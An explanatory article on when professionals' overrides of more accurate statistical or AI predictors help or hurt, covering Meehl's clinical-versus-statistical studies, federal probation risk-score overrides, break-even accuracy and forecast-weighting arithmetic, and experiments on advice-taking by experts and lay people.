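# Expert Overconfidence and Harmful Overrides of More Accurate AI Systems

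## Why experts are allowed to overrule better predictors

Many professionals now see a prediction before they make a decision. Probation officers see risk scores, radiologists see the output of image classifiers, and planners see sales forecasts. Most institutions let the person make the final decision, even where the system has been more accurate. If that decision differs from the system's recommendation, it is an override. When the system is usually right, an override may correct one of its errors or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

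In the United States federal courts, officers who supervise people after a conviction score each of them on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a simple statistical tool with 15 items on such things as criminal history, employment and substance abuse. Scores run from 0 to 18, and 5 or less means low risk. Suppose a man scores 4, and his officer, who knows that he uses drugs, moves him up a level. If police arrest him within two years, the officer caught an error. If they do not, the officer made a harmful override, which replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision. One case is weak evidence, though, because a low-risk person can still be arrested. The officer's best defence is private information, meaning relevant facts that the expert can see and the system cannot. The drug use is a doubtful example, because the tool already has items on substance abuse.

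*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rationale for letting officers override a risk score: the score cannot always capture the individual characteristics that a thorough investigation turns up. Under court policy, overrides should be rare, and the officer must justify each discretionary one in full and get a supervisor's approval.

### The formula and the broken leg

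The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case against unaided judgment in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) count about 20 such comparisons by 1954 and report that the formula equalled or beat the clinician in every one.

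The formulas were often crude. In 1943 Sarbin used an equation to predict college freshmen's grades from an aptitude test score and the high school record. He compared it with counselors who had both of these, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The counselors predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, but were less accurate for men.

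*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies of health and behavior and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Most of these methods were simple by present standards. Grove and Meehl sorted the same studies, counting a difference only if it was at least as large as that between hit rates of 60% and 50%. By that measure, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were about level, and 8 favored the clinician, with no obvious feature in common among the 8. Clinicians' experience made little or no difference. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, but the extra information did not put them ahead.

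Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a .84 probability of going to the movies on Friday night, but the forecaster then learns that the professor broke his femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The forecaster should discard the .84 estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare, but there may be many such rare facts that together affect a good number of cases.

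Grove and Meehl accept this and then ask why the example is so convincing. Anyone can verify a hip cast by looking, and everyone knows that a man in one is very unlikely to go out to the movies. But a parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner may have misread him, and even a real change of heart may be a weak predictor of whether he will reoffend.

The argument breaks down when experts see broken legs too often, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a clinician departs from it in 100. In each of those 100, one of the two is right and the other wrong. If the clinician is right in 60, the total rises to 820; if in 40, it falls to 780. A clinician whose departures were right more often than not would therefore beat the formula overall. Since the studies show clinicians failing to do so, Grove and Meehl conclude that their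 departures tend to be wrong. (How often an expert can afford to be wrong also depends on how accurate the system is.)

Grove and Meehl add a caveat that advocates of formulas sometimes forget. Clinicians also depart from a formula without any special fact in mind, because they weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose that 20 of the 100 departures rest on special facts, or true broken legs, and the clinician is right in 16 of them, while the other 80 are slippage and she is right in 24. She is then right in 780 cases overall. If she gave up only the broken-leg departures, her total would fall to 768, because she would lose the good overrides and keep the slippage. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure.

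The federal supervision data offer more direct evidence, because officers had the tool's score and deliberately departed from it. Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the tool for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher risk level. The study measured predictive accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Among the people whose level officers changed, the tool's original levels scored 0.67 and the adjusted levels 0.56. A blanket policy on sex offenses accounts for part of that drop. For the 13,228 overrides that officers made at their own discretion, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

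Officers used their discretion to put 5,169 people at the "low/moderate" level, nearly all of whom the tool had rated low. Police rearrested 7.6% of them within two years, compared with 20.6% of people in the same discretionary group whom the tool itself had rated low/moderate. The officers' stated reasons help explain this error. They cited substance abuse in about a quarter of discretionary overrides and criminal history in about a tenth, but the tool had already counted both.

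Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, but that probably doesn't explain why the overrides look mistaken. If the overrides were correct, one extra step of supervision would have had to cut these people's rearrest rate from about 20% to under 8%. Cohen and colleagues argue instead that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both classifications, but it had to be the same because both cover the same people. Studies outside the federal courts have found a similar result. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, which covers a similar tool in Ontario, reports overrides in 15.4% of cases, 94.1% of them upward, and generally worse prediction afterwards.

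### Four reasons for an override

Experts overrule a system because they have information it lacks, want something other than the outcome it predicts, dislike taking advice from an algorithm, or overestimate their own judgment. The resulting decisions can look identical, but different observations can distinguish the reasons behind them.

Outcomes can show whether experts have information that an algorithm lacks. If physicians' judgments separate patients who turn out to need treatment from those who do not, even when the algorithm cannot tell their records apart, the physicians are using something the algorithm doesn't have. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turns this into a statistical test and applies it to emergency physicians who treat acute gastrointestinal bleeding, where a standard risk score exists. The paper concludes that an algorithm's higher accuracy is not enough to justify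 automating a task, because the less accurate expert may still have something to add. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expert input to improve decisions, since the expert's knowledge must also be used without introducing her errors.

The expert's knowledge also has to be large enough to change the decision. If treatment makes sense above a probability of 50%, and a radiologist's reading moves the estimate from 10% to 40%, her reading improves the forecast, but the patient still isn't treated. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measured this with a modern AI chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists reading for five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of reader and condition. When both kinds of error were equally harmful, the images where a reader's answer improved the forecast more also tended to be those where it helped the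 decision more, within every pairing. Shah and colleagues then raised the reward for a correct negative to five times that for a correct positive, so that only a probability above five sixths justified a positive call. Under those rewards, the readers' input had any estimated value for the decision in only 7 pairings. Even among the cases where reader and model disagreed most, it had none in about 97%. An override can therefore rest on real private information and still be a mistake, depending on how harmful each kind of error is.

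An expert may accept a system's forecast and still reject its recommendation because she is pursuing an aim the system does not measure. Until recently, federal policy let officers move people convicted of sex offenses to the highest supervision level whatever their score. Where officers used this power, 93% of the people ended up at the top level, and the adjusted levels then predicted rearrest barely better than chance, at 0.51. That is very poor forecasting, but a decision to closely watch anyone whose next offense might be grave should be judged by something other than a count of all arrests. The official rationale combined a concern about forecasting with an aim, citing doubts about how well a general tool predicts for this group as well as community safety. Asking the expert for a probability and a decision separately can show which is at work. If her probability agrees with the system's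 but her decision differs from its recommendation, the dispute is over aims.

Dislike of algorithms is harder to define, partly because writers use the term "algorithm aversion" broadly. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) apply it to any preference for human forecasters over algorithms, and point out that the preference looks like a mistake only where the algorithm does better. The sources they list include a wish for control, moral or emotional unease, harsher reactions to an algorithm's errors than to a person's, and a belief that certain experts have unique knowledge. That last belief may be true. A narrower definition, giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm and not from a person, works better for separating causes. An experiment can test for this by keeping the advice the same and changing only its labeled source.

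Such experiments need a measure of how far people follow advice. Participants make a first estimate, see the advice and then give a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that they travel:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a photograph shows 200 people, is advised that it shows 300, and revises their guess to 240, they have moved 40% of the way toward the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it. A low weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice may be bad.

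Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,500 online participants, who estimated the size of crowds in photographs. Some advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and some as the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, all the advice was correct, and participants gave it about 0.11 more weight when it carried the algorithm label, which is the opposite of aversion. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number, and participants penalized the algorithm for this somewhat more than the crowd. Bad advice reduced the weight by more than 14% under the algorithm label and by 11% under the crowd label. A general distaste for algorithms is therefore a weak default explanation for overrides, at least on a counting task. However, experts may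 respond differently, since lay people guessing at crowds have little professional pride at stake. Other researchers have tested this possibility on national security professionals.

Overconfident experts may overestimate their own accuracy or wrongly rank themselves above the system. Suppose a physician is right in 70% of cases and the system in 90%. If she believes she is right in 80% and knows the system's figure, she overestimates herself but still has reason to defer. If she puts herself at 70% and the system at 60%, she judges her own accuracy correctly but will often overrule the system. Wrongly ranking oneself above the system produces harmful overrides, and it can result from underrating the system as easily as from overrating oneself. Both forms of overconfidence can be detected by asking experts to estimate their own accuracy and the system's, then comparing the estimates with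 the actual rates. Showing experts those rates should reduce overrides caused by a wrong ranking, but should do much less for overrides caused by a difference in aims.

Grove and Meehl responded to clinicians who said that the comparative studies did not apply to them personally. They describe a hypothetical set of 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who claims to be one of those few needs a track record to support the claim. Overconfidence and private information feel the same to the expert, who in both cases believes that this patient is different. In the closing paragraph of his 1954 book, quoted in Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl proposed tallying how often clinicians are right when they say a patient is different.

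### More accurate by what standard

That tally assumes that forecasts should be judged by their average accuracy, and Recht argues that this assumption largely determines the result. Suppose that 100 people have identical records and police later rearrest 30 of them. The Brier score measures each forecast by the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for a rearrest, 0 for none), so lower is better. Forecasting 30% for everyone gives an average of 0.21, the lowest that any single number can achieve, while forecasting 50% gives 0.25. For any group of people with matching records, the best forecast depends only on the group's rearrest rate and the scoring rule. If the future resembles the past, a method that counts past cases will come close to that optimum, and a person with the same data can at most tie with it. Recht concludes that statistical rules win almost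 by definition.

The proof requires that both sides have the same information. A clinician with private information about which 30 of the 100 were heading for arrest would do far better than 0.21. Most clinicians in the 136 studies did have extra information, so the proof alone could not have shown that they would fail to beat the formulas. That is an empirical finding. Recht's other reservations bear more directly on overrides. Populations change and formulas become less accurate, sometimes within a few years, so a system that was more accurate when its makers tested it may not be now. A doctor or trial judge may also weigh benefits to the person in front of them that the score leaves out.

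"More accurate" therefore means more accurate on average, against a stated standard. Rearrest, for example, records what police did, which may differ from what the supervised person did. In other studies the standard is expert opinion. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman compared a 30-item scale with the forecasts of psychiatric staff, and a staff meeting then decided how each patient had fared. Grove and Meehl suspect that this arrangement made the psychiatrists look more accurate, but even so the psychiatrists identified only 52% of the remissions, while the scale identified 90%. In the X-ray study by Shah and colleagues, the majority vote of the other four radiologists was taken as the truth about each image, so a radiologist who alone spotted a real abnormality would be marked wrong.

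## When overriding costs more accuracy than it recovers

Once people agree on a standard of accuracy, they can find out whether overriding helps by counting. On a task with two possible answers, the result depends on the system's accuracy (a), the expert's catch rate (c), which is the share of the system's errors that she overrides, and her false-override rate (f), which is the share of its correct recommendations that she overrides. The system is wrong in a share 1 − a of all cases, so:

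change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × f

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

break-even accuracy = c ÷ (c + f)

If the system is more accurate than this, the expert's overrides lower overall accuracy.

Take an expert who overrides 40% of the system's errors and only 5% of its correct recommendations. She is eight times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, which sounds like good judgment. Her break-even accuracy is 88.9%, and over 1,000 cases her overrides have these effects:

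| System accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | +40 | 67% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | −5 | 47% |
| 95% | 20 | 47.5 | −27.5 | 30% |

The expert's skill is the same in every row of the table, but a more accurate system leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to override by mistake. At 95% accuracy, the system makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. The table may overstate her performance, since experts may catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve.

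The table's last column supports Grove and Meehl's point that, on a task with two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. The number of overrides alone is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a system that is right in two-thirds of cases and people who follow it in two-thirds of cases. Their final accuracy could range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

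When a question has several possible answers, an expert can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose wrongly. If the expert in the table finds the right answer in only half of the errors she overrides, her break-even accuracy drops from 88.9% to 80%. But she can now raise accuracy without being right in most of her overrides, because swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy unchanged. With a 75% accurate system, she would correct 50 errors, spoil 37.5 right answers and replace 50 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Accuracy would rise even though only 36% of her overrides were right.

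The threshold also moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, overriding "healthy" to "diseased" does more good than harm when it is right more than one time in five, while the opposite override has to be right more than four times in five. It therefore makes sense to count correct and incorrect overrides separately for each direction. Breast-screening readers who overrule an AI's recall, for example, avoid false alarms but miss some cancers. Among people whom federal probation officers moved to the "low/moderate" level by discretionary override, police later rearrested 7.6%. As a rough test, if only a rearrest counts as a correct override, those decisions did more good than harm only if missing a future arrest was more than about 12 times as bad as supervising someone too closely.

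### Why disagreement should worry the weaker party

An expert has to choose between her own answer and the system's only when the two differ, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance over those cases alone. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases, the system is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases with two possible answers each, she is right and the system wrong in 80 (0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000), while she is wrong and the system right in 180 (0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000). She is therefore right in 31% of the 260 cases where they disagree.

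Her overall accuracy of 80% is a poor guide to how often she is right when she disagrees with the AI, because those cases include 180 of her 200 errors and only 80 of her 800 correct answers.

Whichever of the two is more accurate overall must be right in more of the disagreements, even if their errors are not independent, because cases of agreement add equally to both scores. With these two accuracies, the expert can be right in at most a third of disagreements, and her share shrinks when the two tend to err on the same cases. If they shared 50 errors instead of the 20 that independence implies, she would be right in only 50 of 200 disagreements.

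An expert who is 80% accurate and always stands by her own answer would have a catch rate of 80% and a false-override rate of 20%. Her break-even accuracy would also be 80%. If she deferred to the AI in a random half of their disagreements, both rates would halve and the break-even accuracy would stay at 80%. Overriding less often would reduce her losses, but she could improve on the AI's accuracy only by choosing the right cases to override.

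Suppose she can do this, and she is right in 96% of 200 clear cases and 76% of the other 800, which still makes 80% overall. If her errors are independent of the system's, she should override only where her own chance of being right, before she sees the recommendation, is higher than the system's. If she overrides only in the clear cases, she corrects about 19 errors and overturns about 7 right answers, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%, with a false-override rate of 0.8%.

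If overconfidence leads her to believe that she is also more than 90% accurate in the ordinary cases, she will override in all 260 disagreements. Her false-override rate rises from 0.8% to 20%, and overall accuracy falls to 80%. She may not notice the decline, because her catch rate also rises, from 19% to 80%, and she can point to 80 errors she corrected.

Even calibrated confidence ratings do not in general show whom to follow, as *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves. Ratings are calibrated when people who say they are "85% sure" are right 85% of the time. Suppose an expert says she is 85% sure in 200 cases and is wrong in 30 of them. In 100 of these cases, the system gives 80% confidence and is right in 80. If all 30 of her errors fall among those 100, she is right in only 70 of them, and the system is the better guide there despite its lower confidence. Finding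 this out requires comparing their records on the same cases.

People distinguish good advice from bad, but only weakly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, endoscopists and online workers. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest, and the systems ranged from a simple regression to ChatGPT 3.5. On average, the systems were right in 77% of cases. People switched only 34% of the time when a system correctly contradicted their first answer, and kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong.

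If people who already agreed with the system kept their answers, these figures imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false-override rate of about 18%. The break-even accuracy is then about 72%, below the systems' 77%, so overriding lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points compared with accepting every recommendation. This loss is an average across very different tasks, and in some datasets people with advice were more accurate than the AI alone.

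*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing the interface made people override the AI less often without making them better at telling when it was wrong. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode 43.8% of its errors and 32.2% of its correct recommendations with the first version of the interface, and 35.4% and 22.6% with the fourth. Overriding lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points with the first version and 8 with the fourth, but the break-even point, the AI accuracy above which overriding does net harm, barely changed, from 58% to 61%.

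### How much weight an expert's forecast deserves

The arithmetic is different for forecasts of quantities, such as next month's sales, because an expert can move part of the way towards the model's forecast. Bates and Granger worked out the basic case in a 1969 paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They blended two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the blend could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

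Let w be the weight on the expert's own forecast, so that 1 − w is her weight on the model's advice. Let E be the typical size of her errors and M that of the model's (their standard deviations), and let r be the correlation between the two. If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the blend has the following error variance, as Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, set out:

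error variance = w²E² + (1 − w)²M² + 2w(1 − w)rEM

Plotted against w, this is a symmetrical U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at:

best weight on the expert = (M² − rEM) ÷ (E² + M² − 2rEM)

Giving the expert zero weight means using the model alone. As the expert's weight increases, the blend's error falls to its lowest point at the best weight, then rises, returning to its starting level at exactly twice that weight. If the expert gets more weight than that, the blend is worse than the model alone.

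Suppose the model's typical error is 10, the expert's is 15, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weight on the expert is (100 − 75) ÷ (225 + 100 − 150), or 0.14, and any weight above 0.29 makes the combined estimate less accurate than the model's alone. The best weight reduces the typical error from 10 to 9.8, while averaging the two estimates equally raises it to 10.9. An expert who moved 60% of the way towards the model's estimate would be taking the advice seriously by most people's standards, but she would still make the result less accurate than the model's alone, because her own estimate would keep a weight of 0.4.

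If the errors are uncorrelated, she deserves much more influence. The best weight on her forecast rises to 0.31 and the limit to 0.62. Even an equal split reduces the typical error to 9.0, and the best blend reduces it to 8.3. Once the correlation passes two-thirds (M ÷ E), the best weight on her forecast is negative, so any ordinary average of the two forecasts is less accurate than the model alone.

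If an overconfident expert believes that her typical error is 10, the same as the model's, the formula recommends equal weights whatever the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, she would expect a typical error of about 8.7 but get 10.9, which is worse than the model's. With a correlation of zero, the same overconfidence would lose some accuracy, but the combined forecast would still be better than the model's.

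These results assume that the expert uses one weight for every case. A true broken leg, such as a factory fire not reflected in the model's forecast, can justify a large weight for one month, even though using that weight every month would be harmful. The formula also measures harm by squared error, which may not match the real costs of forecasting too high or too low.

The calculation assumes unbiased errors, and the best weight on the expert can change a lot if the model is biased. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, suppose the model's forecasts are also 10 too high on average. Her best weight then rises from 0.14 to 0.45, because moving towards her forecast removes part of the bias. Someone who knows about the bias does better to subtract it from the model's forecasts first, which brings her best weight back to 0.14.

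Someone also has to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that uncertainty about the weight adds error, which helps explain why supposedly optimal weights often do worse than a plain average. If the estimate of the weight is independent of the forecasts, the gain from blending disappears once the estimate's standard error exceeds the best weight. The best weight in the example is only 0.14, so a short track record could easily be too little to estimate it precisely enough. The plain average is not a safe default here either, because it does worse than using the model alone, which also requires no estimate.

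### When the expert and the system share evidence

Correlated errors often arise because the expert and the system have looked at the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats each side's knowledge as a set of cues and measures overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who reasoned perfectly would allow for the overlap and could never do worse by seeing the AI's forecast. Someone who treats the AI's forecast as independent of their own knowledge counts the shared cues twice. Researchers have also found this mistake, called correlation neglect, among radiologists.

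Correlation neglect can do harm even without overconfidence. Suppose the expert in the forecasting example knows both error sizes exactly but ignores the correlation of 0.5. She gives her own forecast a weight of 0.31, which would be right if the errors were independent. This is just above the limit of 0.29, so the combined forecast is slightly less accurate than the model's alone.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to two-answer tasks and adds a measure of trust. Trust is the weight a person gives the AI's evidence, divided by the weight she would give it if she reasoned correctly from her beliefs about the overlap. The paper's formulas give the point at which the AI alone becomes more accurate than the person using it. For someone who is 80% accurate by herself, trusts the AI fully and ignores an overlap of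 one half, that point is an AI accuracy of about 86%. If the overlap is only one tenth, it is about 98%. The level of AI accuracy at which a human decision-maker stops being useful therefore varies with the overlap.

Low trust lowers that threshold. Kong and colleagues estimated trust from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. The workers gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of the proper weight. At that level of trust and an overlap of one tenth, the AI alone does better once its accuracy passes about 87%, rather than 98%.

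The workers' results fit this pattern. Those paired with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached 85.1% accuracy, while the model alone scored 88.4%. When they disagreed with it, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still no better than the model alone. With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the actual workers. The workers could read and judge the model's reasoning, which the rule did not take into account, and with the weaker model this apparently helped more than a better general level of trust.

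These models assume that people know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a person who doesn't know this can still combine the AI's forecasts with her own in a way guaranteed to beat hers alone, provided that the AI's forecasts have some minimum relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee holds only when the AI is informative enough, or her own forecasts are noisy enough, to make up for it.

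Positive correlation between human and AI errors seems to be common. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of 43 social science experiments. They tried 12 combinations of task and prompting strategy to make the model's errors less like people's, and only one made the correlation negative.

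The ForecastBench figures also show how misleading the weighting formula can be when its assumptions fail. Mean squared error was 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for the model's. With a correlation of 0.96, the formula would give the human forecasts a slightly negative weight, which suggests ignoring them. But the best statistical recalibration of those same human forecasts cut their error to 0.154, well below the model's uncorrected error. The people had useful information and expressed it on the wrong scale. (Recalibrating the model might have improved its score too.)

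Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that once the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's passes a certain limit, no method of combining their answers and confidence ratings can beat the better of the two. If both are equally accurate and the task has two possible answers, the limit is roughly equal to their accuracy. The limit falls as the number of possible answers grows. In tests on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, combining answers added an average of 4.2 percentage points of accuracy in pairings below the limit and 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those above it.

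The data support the general point that shared errors leave less to gain, but the exact limit is doubtful. Guo and colleagues say their formula is exact only when both parties are close to guessing, and most systems that a professional would want to use are more accurate than that. The claim of impossibility is also hard to reconcile with Kong and colleagues' result that an ideal combination gains at least a little unless one side's evidence already contains the other's. Two equally accurate parties are each right in half of their disagreements, however correlated their errors, so any reliable sign of which one is right should help. An average gain of 0.3 points is consistent with either a strict limit or small gains that get harder to detect as errors overlap. Guo and colleagues also exclude discussions in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had proposed.

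## Do experts discount advice more than lay people? The national security experiment

The formulas for combining forecasts calculate how much weight advice deserves. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured how much weight people actually gave it, and its fourth experiment compared experts with lay people. The experts were 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors. The lay participants were 301 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labor platform.

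All participants guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and estimated the probabilities of one business event and two geopolitical ones. They then saw advice and answered again. Everyone received the same numbers as advice, but some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. For the three events, the advice was the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament, so the "algorithm" was simple averaging rather than modern AI.

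The professionals gave the advice much less weight than the lay participants did, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The professionals' average weight was also below the roughly 0.3 typical of earlier advice-taking studies.

The label had a smaller effect, and the two groups responded to it differently. Lay participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, as participants had in earlier experiments in the series. (On the photograph task, one group of 202 lay participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label.) The professionals heavily discounted advice from both sources. The difference between the groups' responses to the label was about 0.23 standard deviations, well under half the gap between experts and lay people.

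The professionals gave little weight to advice of any kind, so their behavior is not algorithm aversion in the narrow sense. If other experts behave the same way, presenting a system's output as a colleague's opinion would do little to make them follow it.

The two samples differed in gender and age as well as expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay participants, and the professionals were seven years older on average. These differences may not matter much, because neither gender nor age had a noticeable effect among the 202 lay participants who did the photograph task.

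The professionals' area of expertise is less clear. They rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the lay participants. They had no obvious advantage in judging Tesla's sales or a stranger's weight, and the main statistical tests pool all four questions. If they discounted the advice equally on every question, the cause may have been a general reluctance to change their minds rather than their knowledge of geopolitics.

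### Three forecasts are a thin test of accuracy

Logg and colleagues also conclude that the professionals' reluctance made their forecasts less accurate. They scored the final forecasts with a version of the Brier score that adds the squared error for the event happening to the squared error for it not happening, so scores run from 0 (best) to 2. An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens. The photograph task involved no probability, so the accuracy result is based on three forecasts.

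| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| The United Kingdom invokes Article 50, the first formal step in leaving the EU, before July 1, 2017 | 54% | Yes, on March 29 | 0.42 |

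Professionals and lay participants were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but lay participants were more accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues attribute this gap to the professionals' discounting of the advice.

But the advice was poor. Anyone who adopted all three probabilities would have scored 0.68 on average, worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the forecast about sanctions. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice would have averaged 0.18.

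Whether the advice helped a participant therefore depended on their initial forecasts. Someone who began at 50% on all three events and moved halfway towards the advice would have gone from 0.50 to 0.55, which is slightly worse. Someone who began at 70% for Tesla, 50% for sanctions and 30% for Article 50 would have improved from 0.82 to 0.68. The lay participants may have been more like the second person. Still, the result could have changed with a difference of a few days in December or a few thousand cars, so it is weak evidence that experts generally lose accuracy by discounting advice. The professionals also discounted the advice when it was labeled as human, and in that case they did no worse than the lay participants.

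### Trust in oneself and distrust of algorithms

In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues separated trust in oneself from distrust of the adviser by varying which person the algorithm was compared with. They asked 403 online participants to estimate a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing any data on the state, participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. One group chose between a statistical model's estimate and another participant's, and the other between the model's and their own.

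In the first group, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% in the second. Both groups read the same description of the model and were about equally confident in it, so the difference probably came from participants' trust in themselves.

The confidence ratings support this. Participants rated their own estimates at 2.86 on average, while those in the other group rated a fellow participant's at 2.53. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the two sets of estimates should have been about equally good on average, and the higher self-ratings suggest overconfidence relative to other people. But participants who rated themselves still rated the model higher, at 3.72. Their overconfidence made them less likely to choose the model, but most still didn't rank themselves above it.

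Lay people who prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's can still show automation neglect, which means giving a system's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. In a further experiment with 671 lay participants, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people. The advice therefore deserved nearly full weight against a participant's single guess. Participants gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from one randomly chosen person.

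Experiment 3 included no professionals, so it doesn't show whether those in Experiment 4 ranked themselves above the algorithm. Whitecotton's 1996 study of financial analysts provides some evidence on experts' confidence. According to *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), after a couple of practice trials the analysts rated their ability to forecast company earnings, and the more confident ones relied less on a statistical aid in the task that followed. This is only a correlation, and the more confident analysts might have been better forecasters.

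Sieck and Arkes tested whether overconfidence causes students to neglect a decision aid. Participants judged whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide, and they could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom consulted it, did worse than it and were highly overconfident. Feedback did not reduce their overconfidence in the first two experiments. In the third, stronger feedback comparing their confidence with their accuracy did reduce it, and participants then relied more on the equation and made better judgments. Overconfidence can therefore contribute to people neglecting a useful aid, at least when students do an unfamiliar task.

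Experts aren't always overconfident. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1987 study by Keren in which expert bridge players were extremely accurate at estimating their chances of making their contracts, while less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players find out soon after each hand whether they were right. A national security professional may wait years for an outcome, and may never learn what would have happened under a different decision.

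### When knowledge gets in the way of a good rule

An older experiment used a simple rule in place of an algorithm's estimate. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) first tested people on the rules of baseball. Participants then chose which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. For each player, they saw three batting statistics and his team's final position. The researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

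According to Sieck and Arkes, participants who had done badly on the baseball quiz relied more on the rule and picked winners significantly more accurately than the more knowledgeable participants, who were more confident. The latter group's knowledge did not help enough on this task to justify departing from the rule so often. It seems to have given them reasons to treat particular cases as exceptions, much like clinicians who find too many "broken leg" exceptions.

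Arkes co-wrote both papers, and the later one describes the baseball study's evidence for overconfidence as indirect and correlational. Knowledgeable fans may simply have enjoyed working out the answers themselves. The experiment also did not compare the rule with identical advice from a person, so it cannot show that knowledge makes people averse to algorithms in particular.

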